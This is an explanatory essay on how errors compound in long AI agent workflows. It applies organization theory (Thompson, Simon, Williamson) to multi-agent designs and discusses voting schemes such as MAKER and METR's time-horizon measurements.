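# What organization science predicts about compounding errors in long AI agent workflows

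## Kinds of dependence between tasks and how errors multiply

In long AI agent workflows, language models take hundreds or thousands of steps to do a job such as writing a large program or researching a long report. Several models often share the work, and a mistake in one step can ruin work done in another. Organization scientists have studied the same problem for decades in groups of people who divide a job and combine the results. They have theories about how tasks depend on one another, how much effort coordination takes, and when splitting a job is worthwhile. Researchers can test such theories more easily on AI agents than on people, because they can run one job many times under different arrangements and count the failures.

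Suppose a housing ministry wants a report that compares heat pump subsidies in ten countries and then proposes a new scheme. It gives the job to an agent, a language model that works toward a goal over many steps, using tools such as web search and reacting to the results. This agent acts as the orchestrator, a role that an ordinary program can also fill. The orchestrator divides the task, assigns the parts to subagents and combines their results. Here, it gives ten subagents one country each. An eleventh converts their figures into a table of euros per household, a twelfth ranks the countries from that table, and a thirteenth writes the comparison. Two more draft the proposal, one covering grant levels and the other the budget. The orchestrator then assembles the final report.

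Coordination overhead is the extra messages, turns, time and tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) needed to fit the parts of this workflow together. Too little coordination also causes problems. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) opens with an example in which two agents work in parallel on one itinerary, and the only record of the first agent's failure is in its private scratchpad.

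### Thompson's three kinds of interdependence

The fifteen subagents depend on one another in different ways, which are usually described with terms from the sociologist James D. Thompson's book *Organizations in Action* (1967). The ten country studies have pooled interdependence, meaning that the subagents work separately and the orchestrator combines only their results. Conversion, ranking and comparison have sequential interdependence, because each step's output is the next step's input. The grant levels and the budget have reciprocal interdependence, because each must adjust when the other changes. A larger grant per home means the budget covers fewer homes, and if the budget shrinks, the first drafter has to revisit the grant levels.

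Thompson matched a method of coordination to each kind of dependence. Kamps and Pólos (1999), who reconstruct part of his book in formal logic in *Reducing Uncertainty*, list the methods as standardization, plan and mutual adjustment. Standardization suits the pooled country studies. The orchestrator writes one template that fixes the year, the units and the definition of a subsidy, and the ten subagents don't need to exchange messages. The chain needs a plan that sets who goes first and the format of the table at each handoff. The two drafters of the proposal need mutual adjustment because neither of the other methods is enough. They have to exchange drafts until the drafts agree.

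Rules take the least effort, plans take more, and mutual adjustment takes the most, because each needs more communication during the work than the one before. Someone writes a rule once, and applying it to an eleventh country adds almost no work. A plan fits one particular job, and a delay or a changed format at one stage forces a new plan for the stages after it. Mutual adjustment requires messages for as long as the work lasts, and their number is hard to predict. In Thompson's account, units in a chain also share a pooled dependence on the whole organization, and reciprocally dependent units have all three kinds of dependence, so the coordination effort adds up. Some evidence from human offices supports the general direction. Daft and Lengel (1986) cite a 1976 study by Van de Ven, Delbecq and Koenig in which communication within departments increased with the interdependence of the people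 in them.

Thompson derived advice about grouping from the cost ranking. *The Propositions of James D. Thompson* (Nickols, 2019) reprints it. Organizations try to put reciprocally dependent positions together in one local group with some autonomy. If no positions are reciprocally dependent, they group the sequentially dependent ones, and if there are none of those either, they group similar positions so that common rules can cover them. In the heat pump report, one subagent should therefore probably write both the grant levels and the budget, while ten can divide the countries among themselves. Such grouping works well on jobs with what Herbert Simon called near-decomposability, meaning that their parts interact much more within groups than between them.

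Two objections from within organization science bear on any attempt to forecast with this scheme. One is that it ranks without measuring. Victor and Blackburn (1987), in *Interdependence*, repeat a question from earlier critics, McCann and Galbraith: "are three pooled interdependencies greater or less than one reciprocal interdependency?" Thompson's scheme has no answer to that. Victor and Blackburn propose an index instead. Some of a unit's results depend on its own actions alone (call the size of that effect R), some on another unit's actions alone (F), and some on whether the two units' actions match (B). The unit's dependence is then

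(F² + B²) / (R² + F² + B²)

which runs from 0 for purely pooled work to 1 for a unit whose results lie wholly in other hands. One could estimate it for agents by altering one agent's output and recording how far another's success moves, though that is a good deal more trouble than sorting tasks under three names.

Raveendran, Silvestri and Gulati (2020) raise the other objection in *The Role of Interdependence in the Micro-Foundations of Organization Design*. The classic studies assumed that managers understood a task well enough to design around its dependencies before anyone began, but much present work is less predictable, and people discover the dependencies as they go. An orchestrator that splits the job before any subagent has opened a document relies on the same assumption, whether or not it holds. If it treats the grant levels and the budget as separate parts and joins them only at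 the end, the two drafts can contradict each other even if each is sound on its own.

Thompson wrote about what organizations try to do and how much effort coordination takes, not about error rates. We have to infer that when a job needs mutual adjustment and agents skip the messages it requires, the parts they produce are likely to fit together poorly. A fair test therefore has to record coordination overhead as well as success.

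### Multiplying step reliabilities

If n steps must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the job succeeds with probability p^n. At 99% per step, a 100-step job succeeds about 37% of the time, and a 500-step job less than 1% of the time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives 69 steps as the point where the chance of success at that rate falls below 50%.

The formula applies whether or not the steps come one after another. If ten country studies must all be right, and each has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that they all are is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The chance is the same for a chain of ten steps at 95% each, so pooled parts and sequential steps are equally fragile when every part must be correct.

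By the same formula, the longest job with an even chance of success is ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, or roughly 0.69/(1 − p). That is about 7 steps at 90% reliability per step, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) makes the general argument that once step accuracy is high, gains that look small on a single-step test make much longer jobs feasible. The derivation assumes that accuracy stays constant over the task, but in the paper's own experiments it did not.

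A figure like "99% per step" also means little unless a step is defined. If every step is split in half, each half must be about 99.5% reliable to keep the overall reliability the same. So the per-step reliability p and the number of steps n must use the same unit, whether that is a tool call, a subtask or an hour of work. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, avoids counting steps by using the 50% time horizon, which is the task length, measured in skilled human working time, at which its fitted curve predicts an agent has a 50% chance of success.

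If n agents attempt the same part independently, each with probability p of being right, and one success is enough, the chance of getting at least one right answer is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Five agents that are each right 90% of the time succeed 59% of the time if the job needs all five, but fail only once in 100,000 tries if it needs just one. The effect of adding agents therefore depends on whether they bring new required parts, which lower the chance of success, or new attempts at an existing part, which raise it. The benefit of repeated attempts holds only if something can recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. A program's test suite may do that, but an orchestrator that picks among five reports at random is right 90% of the time, the same as a single agent.

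Both formulas assume that errors are independent, which is a strong assumption for copies of one model. If the ten country subagents all misread the same instruction, they fail together, and if they all read it correctly, they mostly succeed together. Shared errors therefore help when every part must succeed. If the errors coincide completely, ten required parts all succeed 95% of the time instead of 60%. But shared errors also make alternative attempts less useful, and if they coincide completely, five attempts are no more likely to produce a success than one.

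*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests the baseline by having agents work through long chains of dependent calls to software services. The benchmark also sets each segment of a chain as a separate task, so the product of the separate pass rates can be compared with the pass rate on full chains. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the segments on their own. At that rate, twenty independent segments would all succeed about 35% of the time, but the model completed 72.7% of the full chains. In the benchmark's wider comparison, the predicted and observed rates were both about 84% at two segments, but at twenty the predicted rate was 41% and the observed rate was 74%.

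That is a large miss, but part of it comes from how chains are graded. A chain passes if its final answer and state are correct and it passes the earlier checks that later work depends on, so a run can skip intermediate checks that a separate task would have required. The paper attributes the rest to real competence. Forecasts depend heavily on how much each contributes, which the headline numbers don't show.

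*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long tasks, reaches the compatible conclusion that independent compounding is a useful null model but not a confirmed law. It describes runs as either going fine or derailing badly, with a trigger that nobody can yet predict reliably. This is consistent with the direction of the *APIFlow-Bench* result, because for a given average step reliability, failures concentrated in a few bad runs leave more runs entirely clean than p^n would suggest.

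### How far an error travels

An error spreads further in sequential work than in pooled work. If the subagent for Denmark reports the wrong grant, the Danish row is wrong, and perhaps the ranking, but the other nine studies are unaffected. If the conversion step uses an old exchange rate, the error carries into the ranking and then into the comparison that explains the ranking, while the prose still reads well.

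*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) calls this pattern history error accumulation. An early mistake, such as a missing filter or a wrong identifier, gets into an intermediate table, later steps reuse the table as if it were correct, and the output is internally consistent but wrong. As the working material grows, agents also tend to make local fixes instead of rechecking their earlier assumptions.

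When one error spoils every later step, a chain loses more work on average than pooled tasks do. If ten pooled parts are each 95% reliable, an average of 9.5 come out right. In a chain of n steps, each with reliability p, the average number of sound steps is p + p² + … + p^n, which is 7.6 for ten steps at 95%. With a hundred steps at 99% reliability, the averages are 99 for pooled work and 63 for the chain. The chance of a perfect result is the same in both arrangements, so scoring only perfect results hides the difference.

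Mistakes are also easier to repair in pooled work than in a chain. If the orchestrator finds a mistake in the Danish study, it orders one new study, which has a 95% chance of success. If it finds a mistake in step three of a ten-step chain, it must redo steps three to ten, and all eight succeed only 66% of the time. Pooled work has this advantage only if someone can find which part is wrong, rather than just that the report contains a mistake.

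The available evidence suggests that later steps seldom catch an earlier mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites TRAVERSE, an analysis of 2,518 recorded agent runs, in which agents seldom noticed their own mistakes and in many runs never corrected the first one. Recorded runs cannot fully separate the effect of an error from the difficulty of the task, since hard tasks produce more errors and more failures. An experiment by Sinha and colleagues comes closer to a causal test. They gave the model the knowledge and the plan it needed, inserted wrong outputs into its history, and found that its later accuracy dropped.

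The obvious remedy is to check the work between parts. Suppose a check follows each of the ten steps, and the agent redoes a step once if the check finds an error. If the checks catch every error, each step's reliability rises from 95% to 99.75%, and the whole job's reliability rises from 60% to about 98%. If they catch half the errors, the job's reliability reaches only 77%. The arithmetic is the same for pooled parts and chains, but checks help chains more because they also keep the errors they catch out of later steps.

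How good a check can be depends on the kind of work, as Nickols's list of Thompson's propositions suggests. Organizations judge a unit by whether it follows the rules when rules control the dependence, and by whether it fills its quota when schedules do. Under mutual adjustment, they fall back on how much confidence neighbouring units express in it. A simple program can tell whether a country study follows the template, but another agent has to judge whether the grant levels and the budget suit each other. If that agent runs on the same model, it may well have the same blind spot.

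Splitting a task among agents adds handoffs, each of which can fail. A hundred-step chain with 99% reliability per step succeeds about 37% of the time. If the chain is split among ten agents and each of the nine handoffs succeeds 98% of the time, the chance of success drops to about 31%. To make up the loss, the shorter assignments would have to raise step reliability from 99% to about 99.2%. An agent with less material to keep track of might plausibly manage that small improvement. Whether to split a sequential job depends largely on whether the gain in step reliability outweighs the handoff failures, which experimenters can measure.

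The formula p^n does not fit reciprocal work, because a finished part may have to change when another part does. In a crude model where each correction forces an average of m further corrections in other parts, one initial error leads to 1/(1 − m) corrections in all, provided m is below 1. That is two corrections when m is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. If m is 1 or more, the expected number has no limit, and the drafters of the grant levels and the budget could keep revising until they run out of tokens. Exchanges between agents may also add errors. According to *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), messages between language-model agents drift in meaning over successive rounds even when no single message contains an obvious mistake. Frederick Brooks blamed much the same communication burden among human programmers when he argued that adding people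 to a late software project makes it later.

### Forecasts

Chance results can easily seem to confirm predictions about teams of agents. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* compared three set-ups on simulated retail customer service: one in which agents call up a trace themselves, one in which the surrounding software intervenes, and one without coordination. In one series of runs, the first set-up beat the second on 27 of 100 paired tasks and lost on 9, a lead of 18 percentage points that was statistically significant by the usual test. The researchers then repeated the comparison with a different random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a run, and the first set-up trailed by 3 points. This suggests that a difference of ten or fifteen points from a single series of runs is weak evidence either way.

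The forecasts below compare jobs whose steps are equally difficult. Where the number of agents varies, the total token budget stays the same. An observation counts against a forecast only if it recurs when the test is repeated.

| Case | Forecast | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled parts | The chance that every part is right falls as parts are added, but the share of good parts holds steady. | The share of good parts falls as the number of parts grows. |
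| Sequential steps | An early error that goes unnoticed spoils later work, so a chain yields less sound work than the same number of pooled parts. | Chains yield as much sound work as pooled parts, because later steps regularly repair earlier errors. |
| Reciprocal parts | Splitting the work between agents raises coordination overhead and lowers success compared with one agent. | Teams match or beat a single agent on such work, with no more overhead than on pooled work. |
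| Added agents | Extra attempts help where a reliable test can pick out a success. Extra required parts and handoffs hurt unless shorter assignments make each step more reliable. | Extra attempts bring no gain despite a reliable test, or success rises with more handoffs while step reliability stays flat. |
| Division into checked parts | Success rises with the share of errors that the checks catch, and the gain is greatest in long chains. | Checks that catch and correct many errors leave the success of whole jobs unchanged. |

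## Simon's watchmakers and a million-step run

The forecast that checked parts help most in long chains has a well-known precedent in *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962), which tells a parable about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora. Both made fine watches of about 1,000 parts, and new customers phoned them constantly. Whenever Tempus put down an unfinished watch to take a call, it fell to pieces and he had to start again, and he eventually lost his shop. Hora prospered because he built his watches from subassemblies of ten parts that held together once complete. Ten of these made a larger subassembly, and ten of the larger ones made a watch, so when he took a call, he lost only his work on the current subassembly.

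### The arithmetic of interruptions

Suppose the phone has a 1% chance of ringing each time a watchmaker places a part. Tempus finishes a watch only if he places 1,000 parts in a row without a call, which has a probability of 0.99^1000, or about 43 in a million. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies per watch (100 small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself), but each takes only ten placements, and he gets through ten without a call 90% of the time.

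Simon combined three ratios to estimate how much longer Tempus takes than Hora. Hora must complete 111 times as many assemblies as Tempus. But Tempus loses about 100 parts' worth of work at each interruption, 20 times Hora's loss of about five, and he needs roughly 20,000 times as many attempts to complete an assembly. Tempus therefore takes about 20 × 20,000 / 111 times as long, which Simon rounded to 4,000.

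An exact count gives about half that. Let E(n) be the expected number of placements it takes to get n in a row, when each goes uninterrupted with probability q. The watchmaker first gets n − 1 in a row, then makes one more placement, and with probability 1 − q has to start over. So E(n) = E(n − 1) + 1 + (1 − q)E(n), and the solution is

E(n) = (1/q^n − 1) / (1 − q)

Tempus needs about 2.3 million placements per watch. Hora needs 10.57 per assembly, or about 1,170 per watch, so the true ratio is just under 2,000. Simon's shortcut counts only five placements for each of Hora's attempts, but nine in ten attempts succeed, and each success takes ten placements. The corrected ratio is still more than large enough to support his argument.

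Hora's advantage depends far more on how often the phone rings. With one call per thousand placements, it shrinks to a factor of 1.5. With no calls, Hora is slower than Tempus because he needs 110 extra placements to fit the subassemblies together. He breaks even at about one call per 4,800 placements, when Tempus would finish four in five watches on the first attempt. Splitting a job adds similar overhead for an orchestrator, so by this reasoning a job that usually succeeds on the first attempt is seldom worth splitting.

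### Near-decomposability

Hora's method also requires a watch in which ten parts can hold together without the other 990. Simon called systems with this structure nearly decomposable, and he explained the idea with a building. Its outer walls insulate perfectly, the walls between rooms insulate well, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within each room even out after a few hours, while the rooms still differ. After a few days the whole building is at nearly one temperature.

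If the rates of heat flow between cubicles are written as a matrix, with each room's cubicles listed together, the large numbers fall into square blocks along the diagonal and the numbers outside the blocks are small or zero. Simon concluded that each room behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run. Once temperatures have evened out within each room, one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building's temperature.

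A short handoff between agents is justified when a summary contains everything the receiving agent needs. In the heat pump report, the subagent for Denmark works through dozens of documents, translations and false starts that strongly affect one another, but the orchestrator needs only the finished row of figures. No such summary exists for the grant levels and budget, because each depends on the other.

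Simon thought near-decomposability was common in nature and society because, of the possible complex systems, those with stable intermediate forms are the ones that had time to evolve. A ministry's question hasn't gone through that selection. Some jobs divide cleanly into parts because people designed them that way, as with a standard form or a well-structured program, but an orchestrator can't assume that an arbitrary job does.

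### When nobody hears the phone

The parable depends on Tempus and Hora knowing at once when they have been interrupted, and on finished subassemblies staying sound. But an agent's error, like the old exchange rate in the heat pump report, may leave no trace.

Suppose instead that the phone never rings, but each placement has a 1% chance of going wrong without anyone noticing. Tempus then produces 43 sound watches per million, while Hora produces 14 because he makes 1,110 placements per watch instead of 1,000. Subassemblies alone therefore do not protect against silent errors, and they slightly increase the number of chances to make one.

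Hora needs a test at the end of each assembly. If the test catches every fault and he rebuilds whatever fails, he makes about 1,230 placements per watch and every watch is sound. If it catches 99% of faulty assemblies, 89% of his watches are sound. If it catches only 90%, the share falls to 31%, because each watch takes 111 assemblies and a fault can get past the test at any of them.

Simon's second example includes an explicit test of each partial result. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, and a burglar who tries combinations blindly needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, about 500 are enough. The clicks account for the whole reduction, since the task is otherwise the same. Simon required a partial result to represent "recognizable progress toward the goal" to count as a stable subassembly.

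Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had an agent compute MD5, a fixed procedure that turns a text into a 32-character code. This took 196 dependent tool calls, and the agent had to copy four large numbers from each call to the next. The model was gpt-oss-120b, which uses only about 5.5 billion of its parameters for each token. Of the 34 runs on one hosting provider that produced a code, 21 were right. In the other 13, the tools computed correctly, but the agent passed one of them a wrong number, which made every later result wrong. These errors were hard to notice because a wrong code looks just like a right one. Another 71 runs failed visibly by producing no code, some of them because the researchers had aborted them.

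In a harder version, Pai and Xian replaced the tools with a second copy of the model, which they sampled three times per operation, taking the majority answer. Voting removed most of the arithmetic slips, but it didn't cover the numbers that the first agent carried between calls. Runs with a carrying error still failed, even when a program automatically corrected every wrong arithmetic result.

Agents do repair some errors unprompted. *MASIF* (2026) analyses local errors inside multi-agent runs, which it calls implicit failures. An agent corrected the error in 20.3% of cases and worked around it in 14.3%. In many of the other cases, a tool happened to block the damage or the error happened to have no effect, so recovery isn't reliable in a workflow without checks.

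### What each layer loses

Hora's upper levels add little work because each subassembly keeps all ten of its parts as it moves up. In a human hierarchy, each level passes on instructions and reports, and can lose some of their content. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, based a theory of the limits of the firm on this loss. In his model, as set out by van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, a subordinate fulfils a fraction α of what the superior intends, with α below 1. The losses accumulate, so a firm with n levels fulfils α^(n−1) of the intentions at the top.

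Suppose a director has ten managers who each have ten workers, and α is 0.9. The managers' instructions reflect 90% of what the director wants, and the workers carry out 90% of those instructions, so the hundred workers do as much useful work as 81 perfectly directed ones. If the firm adds a fourth level and employs 1,000 workers, it gets the useful work of 729. Output has risen ninefold while the wage bill has risen tenfold. The same happens with every further level, and at some point growing reduces the firm's profit.

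A manager with fewer subordinates can explain more to each, but smaller teams also require more levels. With five subordinates per manager, a hundred workers need four levels instead of three, so the fraction that survives each level has to rise from 90% to more than 93.2% before the firm gains anything. The same calculation applies to adding a tier of sub-orchestrators so that each orchestrator handles fewer subagents.

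Williamson took his evidence from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass on stories and drawings in a chain. In one series, eighteen people redrew a picture of an owl, each copying the previous drawing, and the last drawing was recognizably a cat. Other economists disputed the conclusion about firms. Calvo and Wellisz argued in 1978 that supervision doesn't limit a firm's size if employees can't tell when anyone is watching them. Marris and Mueller argued in 1980 that errors grow only in proportion to the length of the chain, and that monitoring could hold them in check. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject the second argument, saying that no copy can be more faithful than its original.

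That reply is fair for people who pass on what they remember. It is weaker for software, because an orchestrator can easily forward the original request word for word to every tier, and a subagent can check its own brief against it. Agents lose content mainly when they summarise, so α depends partly on how the system is designed.

*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) estimated the corresponding losses from recorded agent runs. When a search returned a single result, the agent mentioned it in its next turn 57.1% of the time. In a separate set of 1,012 multi-agent runs, about one brief in sixteen led to work that missed what the sender wanted. If both rates hold at every level, a two-tier team keeps 53.6% of the findings that one agent reading everything would keep, a three-tier team keeps 28.7%, and a four-tier team keeps 15.4%.

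These percentages probably overstate the loss. He's measure counts a useless search result as a lost finding even though the agent was right to ignore it. He also treats an off-target brief as a total loss, and assumes that a subagent's whole report is at least as likely to be lost on its way up as a single search result. The decline with depth is more believable than the rate these percentages imply.

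Adding layers also helps in He's model. If 2% of findings are wrong and an orchestrator reads 100 of them directly, the chance that all of them are correct is 13%. If it reads ten summaries instead, the chance is 82%. He concludes that two or three tiers are best at typical sizes. But the 82% assumes that a summary of ten findings is wrong no more often than a single finding, which is true only if the subagents catch most of the errors below them. The benefit of layers therefore depends on the same condition as the benefit of Hora's subassemblies.

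### A vote on every step

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took Hora's method to its limit. Their system, MAKER, solves the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for twenty disks. In earlier tests, reasoning models asked to write out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks. With more disks, their success rate fell to zero.

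MAKER makes a fresh call to a model for every move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy that always works, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returns one move and the resulting position, and both go into the next prompt. The prompt leaves out the rest of the run's history, so old mistakes and clutter can't build up in it.

For each move, the system collects answers until one of them is k votes ahead of every other. To see how reliable this is, let p be the chance that a single answer is right, and assume the worst case, in which all wrong answers agree with each other. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. It has some number w of wrong votes and w + k right ones, so its probability is p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w. Now turn every right vote into a wrong one and every wrong vote into a right one. The new sequence ends with the wrong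 answer k ahead, and its probability is p^w × (1 − p)^(w+k). The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second, whatever w is. All possible sequences pair off like this, so the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The average number of votes is close to k/(2p − 1) when the vote is nearly always right. The results below are for p = 0.99 and a job of exactly one million steps.

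| Required lead k | Chance that a step goes wrong | Average votes per step | Chance that all million steps succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1.0 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 2.0 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 3.1 | 36% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 4.1 | 99% |

Requiring a lead of one more vote at each step turns a probable failure into a near-certain success. Each increase of k by one also allows a job about 99 times as long at the same overall reliability, so a hundred million steps would need a lead of only five. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, and the total computation grows only slightly faster than the number of steps.

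Voting would become impractical if each call had to make many moves. Meyerson and colleagues count two answers as the same vote only if they match exactly, and a model that is right 99% of the time per step rarely gets a long series entirely right. With 1,000 moves per call, the expected cost of the job would be roughly 23,000 times as high. Tempus faces the same odds, and has to start about 23,000 watches to finish one.

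Before the vote, MAKER also discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. In the researchers' data, answers of up to about 700 tokens were wrong on the order of once in a thousand, and longer ones about once in ten. The researchers first used a program to repair badly formatted answers. When they discarded those answers instead, the first two votes were both wrong on fewer steps.

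The researchers estimated error rates and costs on a random sample of steps before the full run. They chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning, and a lead of three votes, aiming for a 95% chance of success. By the formula, a three-vote lead suits an error rate between about 0.02% and 0.37% per step. It required at least three calls per move, so the run needed more than three million calls. Among the commercial models they priced, gpt-4.1-mini was the cheapest by thousands of dollars. The open model gpt-oss-20b would have been even cheaper, but its hosting service was less reliable. A more expensive reasoning model would have cost more even if it never made a mistake, because of the number of moves.

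The run made no errors. One completed run can't show whether the system succeeds 60% or 99% of the time, but the votes on individual steps are much better evidence. After the first three rounds, the number of undecided steps fell exponentially, as the theory predicts.

### How far the million-step result carries

Cognizant's announcement of the result, *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), describes the approach as "a practical path for scaling LLM intelligence to organizational and societal levels". That is a large claim to base on a puzzle whose solution procedure was in the prompt. A few lines of ordinary code can execute that procedure faster and without error. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to study execution separately from planning. They also tried having agents split the problem themselves and vote on the split, which gave promising early results on multiplying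 large numbers.

Hanoi also suits voting because every position has one correct next move under the given strategy, and one correct way to write it. Ten subagents asked for a paragraph on Danish subsidies will write ten different paragraphs, so none will ever be three votes ahead. Another model could judge which paragraphs agree in substance, but that would add a new source of errors.

The run's handoffs were also unusually reliable. Even if each of a million handoffs has only a one-in-a-million chance of losing something important, the chance that none does is 37%. MAKER meets this standard because the next call needs only the positions of twenty disks, and because the votes cover the new position as well as the move. In the MD5 experiment, the carried numbers were just as compact, but no vote covered them. A subagent's summary of a long search is not compact in this sense, and it is hard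 to vote on.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found a puzzle on which the method fails in fewer than 200 moves. In Checkers Jumping, two blocks of n coloured pieces must swap places along a single row, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The prompt again included a working strategy. With one call per move and a required lead of three votes, OpenAI's o4-mini solved 76% of the puzzles that take 143 moves, 16% of those that take 168 and none of those that take 195.

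Voting failed at the difficult sizes because a few steps were wrong more than half the time, although both models made almost no errors on most steps. Length was not the reason, since GPT-5.2 solved 96% of its 288-move puzzles by voting and none of its 255-move puzzles. When the copies of a model keep making the same mistake, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. If p, the chance that a single vote is right, is 0.45, requiring a lead of three votes gives the right answer 35% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten gives it 12% of the time.

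The models made oddly trivial mistakes, miscounting long rows of identical checkers so that the board in their answers was one piece too short or too long. In Hanoi every disk has its own number, and Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the checkers would help. If so, the difficulty of a step depends on how the workflow writes down its intermediate results, which a designer can change. It also means that a designer can't predict from an average error rate whether voting will work.

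Pushkin and Abbé propose having the model look further ahead when its first answers for a step disagree. The model plays out eight moves at a time, from the current position and from the one before it, and the system uses these overlapping sequences to vote on the disputed step. o4-mini solved 76% of the 195-move puzzles this way, but used nearly five times as many tokens as with plain voting. The comparison is slightly unfair to MAKER, because the plain-voting version did not discard suspect answers. Pushkin and Abbé doubt that discarding them would have made plain voting succeed, since a short, tidy answer can still be wrong.

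The Hanoi run may have come close to the same trouble. Meyerson and colleagues report that in two independent passes over 10,000 random steps, no step went wrong both times. But at their error rates, each pass contained at most a few dozen errors, and chance alone would rarely make two of them coincide, so the result cannot exclude a handful of bad steps among a million. The full run did contain some. One step took 18 rounds of voting, which suggests that the model was wrong there almost as often as it was right. If it had been wrong a little more often, the run might well have failed.

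Other work supports the view that Hanoi is an easy case in this respect. Pushkin and Abbé found that o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every step with up to twelve disks. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports a test with ten disks whose labels were shuffled to prevent the models from reciting a memorised solution. The failures were consistent with an accumulation of small random errors, the kind that voting removes. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) gives a mathematical theory in which division and cross-checking together keep errors low at great depth, and cites MAKER as an example. It describes the match as only structural, because the theory covers checks that follow fixed logical rules, and a vote among random samples does not follow such rules.

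Single steps are not always the best size for an assignment, either. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, turn the trade-off between crowded contexts and lossy handoffs into a formula. Suppose each step already in the context adds a to the failure rate of the next one, and each handoff costs h. If a new agent takes over every m steps, the average cost per step is about h/m for handoffs and am/2 for the fuller context. The sum is smallest at

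m = √(2h/a)

In their illustration, each handoff has a 2% chance of introducing an error, and each step an agent has already done raises its error rate by 0.2 percentage points, so an agent should do four or five steps before handing over. MAKER's handoffs introduce almost no errors, so the best number of steps per agent falls to one. If an agent's accuracy doesn't decline as its context fills, splitting the work has no benefit under the formula.

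Anchan and Sen tested the model on an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. They measured how quickly a single agent's accuracy declined and the loss from each handoff. From these, they calculated that a chain of five-step agents should begin to outperform a single agent at ten transactions. The chain did outperform it at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, with a success rate within nine percentage points of the prediction each time. That is a good result for a forecast made from separate measurements, though it comes from one AI model on one task. They ran no ledger shorter than 20 transactions, so the predicted crossover at ten remains untested.

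## METR's measurements of how long a task agents can finish

Anchan and Sen could count steps because each step in their ledger was one transaction. Most jobs have no such natural unit, so METR measures tasks by how long they take skilled humans. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which announced the method, justifies it on the grounds that agents seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills and knowledge that single steps require. If so, success should fall as tasks get longer, even when the individual steps are no harder. METR did find that human completion time strongly predicts whether a model succeeds.

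### From timed people to a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, and METR has since enlarged its set of tasks. Time Horizon 1.1, the version it used for most of 2026, contains 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Each task has written instructions and a program that marks the result as pass or fail.

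METR first times people on the tasks. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to finish as fast as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Typically about four people try each task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's value instead.

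METR then connects the model to a scaffold, the software that supplies tools and runs the loop of actions and results. It tests scaffolds on a small set of development tasks, picks one, and usually runs the agent six to eight times on every task in the main set. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating before METR counts the results.

For each agent, METR fits a curve for the chance of passing a task of human length t:

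p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of t. At t = h the chance is exactly one half, so h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls on either side of it. A task's weight in the fit is one over the square root of the size of its family, so a family of sixteen similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones. Solving for t gives the length at which the agent succeeds with any other probability p:

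t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is the 50% horizon, h, divided by 4^(1/β). It is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1, and a tenth if β is 0.6. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, it was close to a tenth, at a little over one hour compared with about 12 hours.

Each part of a long workflow must succeed far more than 80% of the time, but METR publishes no 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Taken at face value, a curve with β = 0.6 would give an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds. That figure isn't believable, but it shows that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to reliability on short tasks.

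Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for 12 hours. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks near its horizon, rather than being 50% on each. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 passed about a third every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

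This pattern limits how much extra attempts help. If only the mixed third of tasks behave like coin tosses, at least one of five attempts will succeed on about 66% of tasks, compared with 97% if every task were a coin toss. The figure is lower because repetition doesn't help with tasks the model always fails.

### A faster trend

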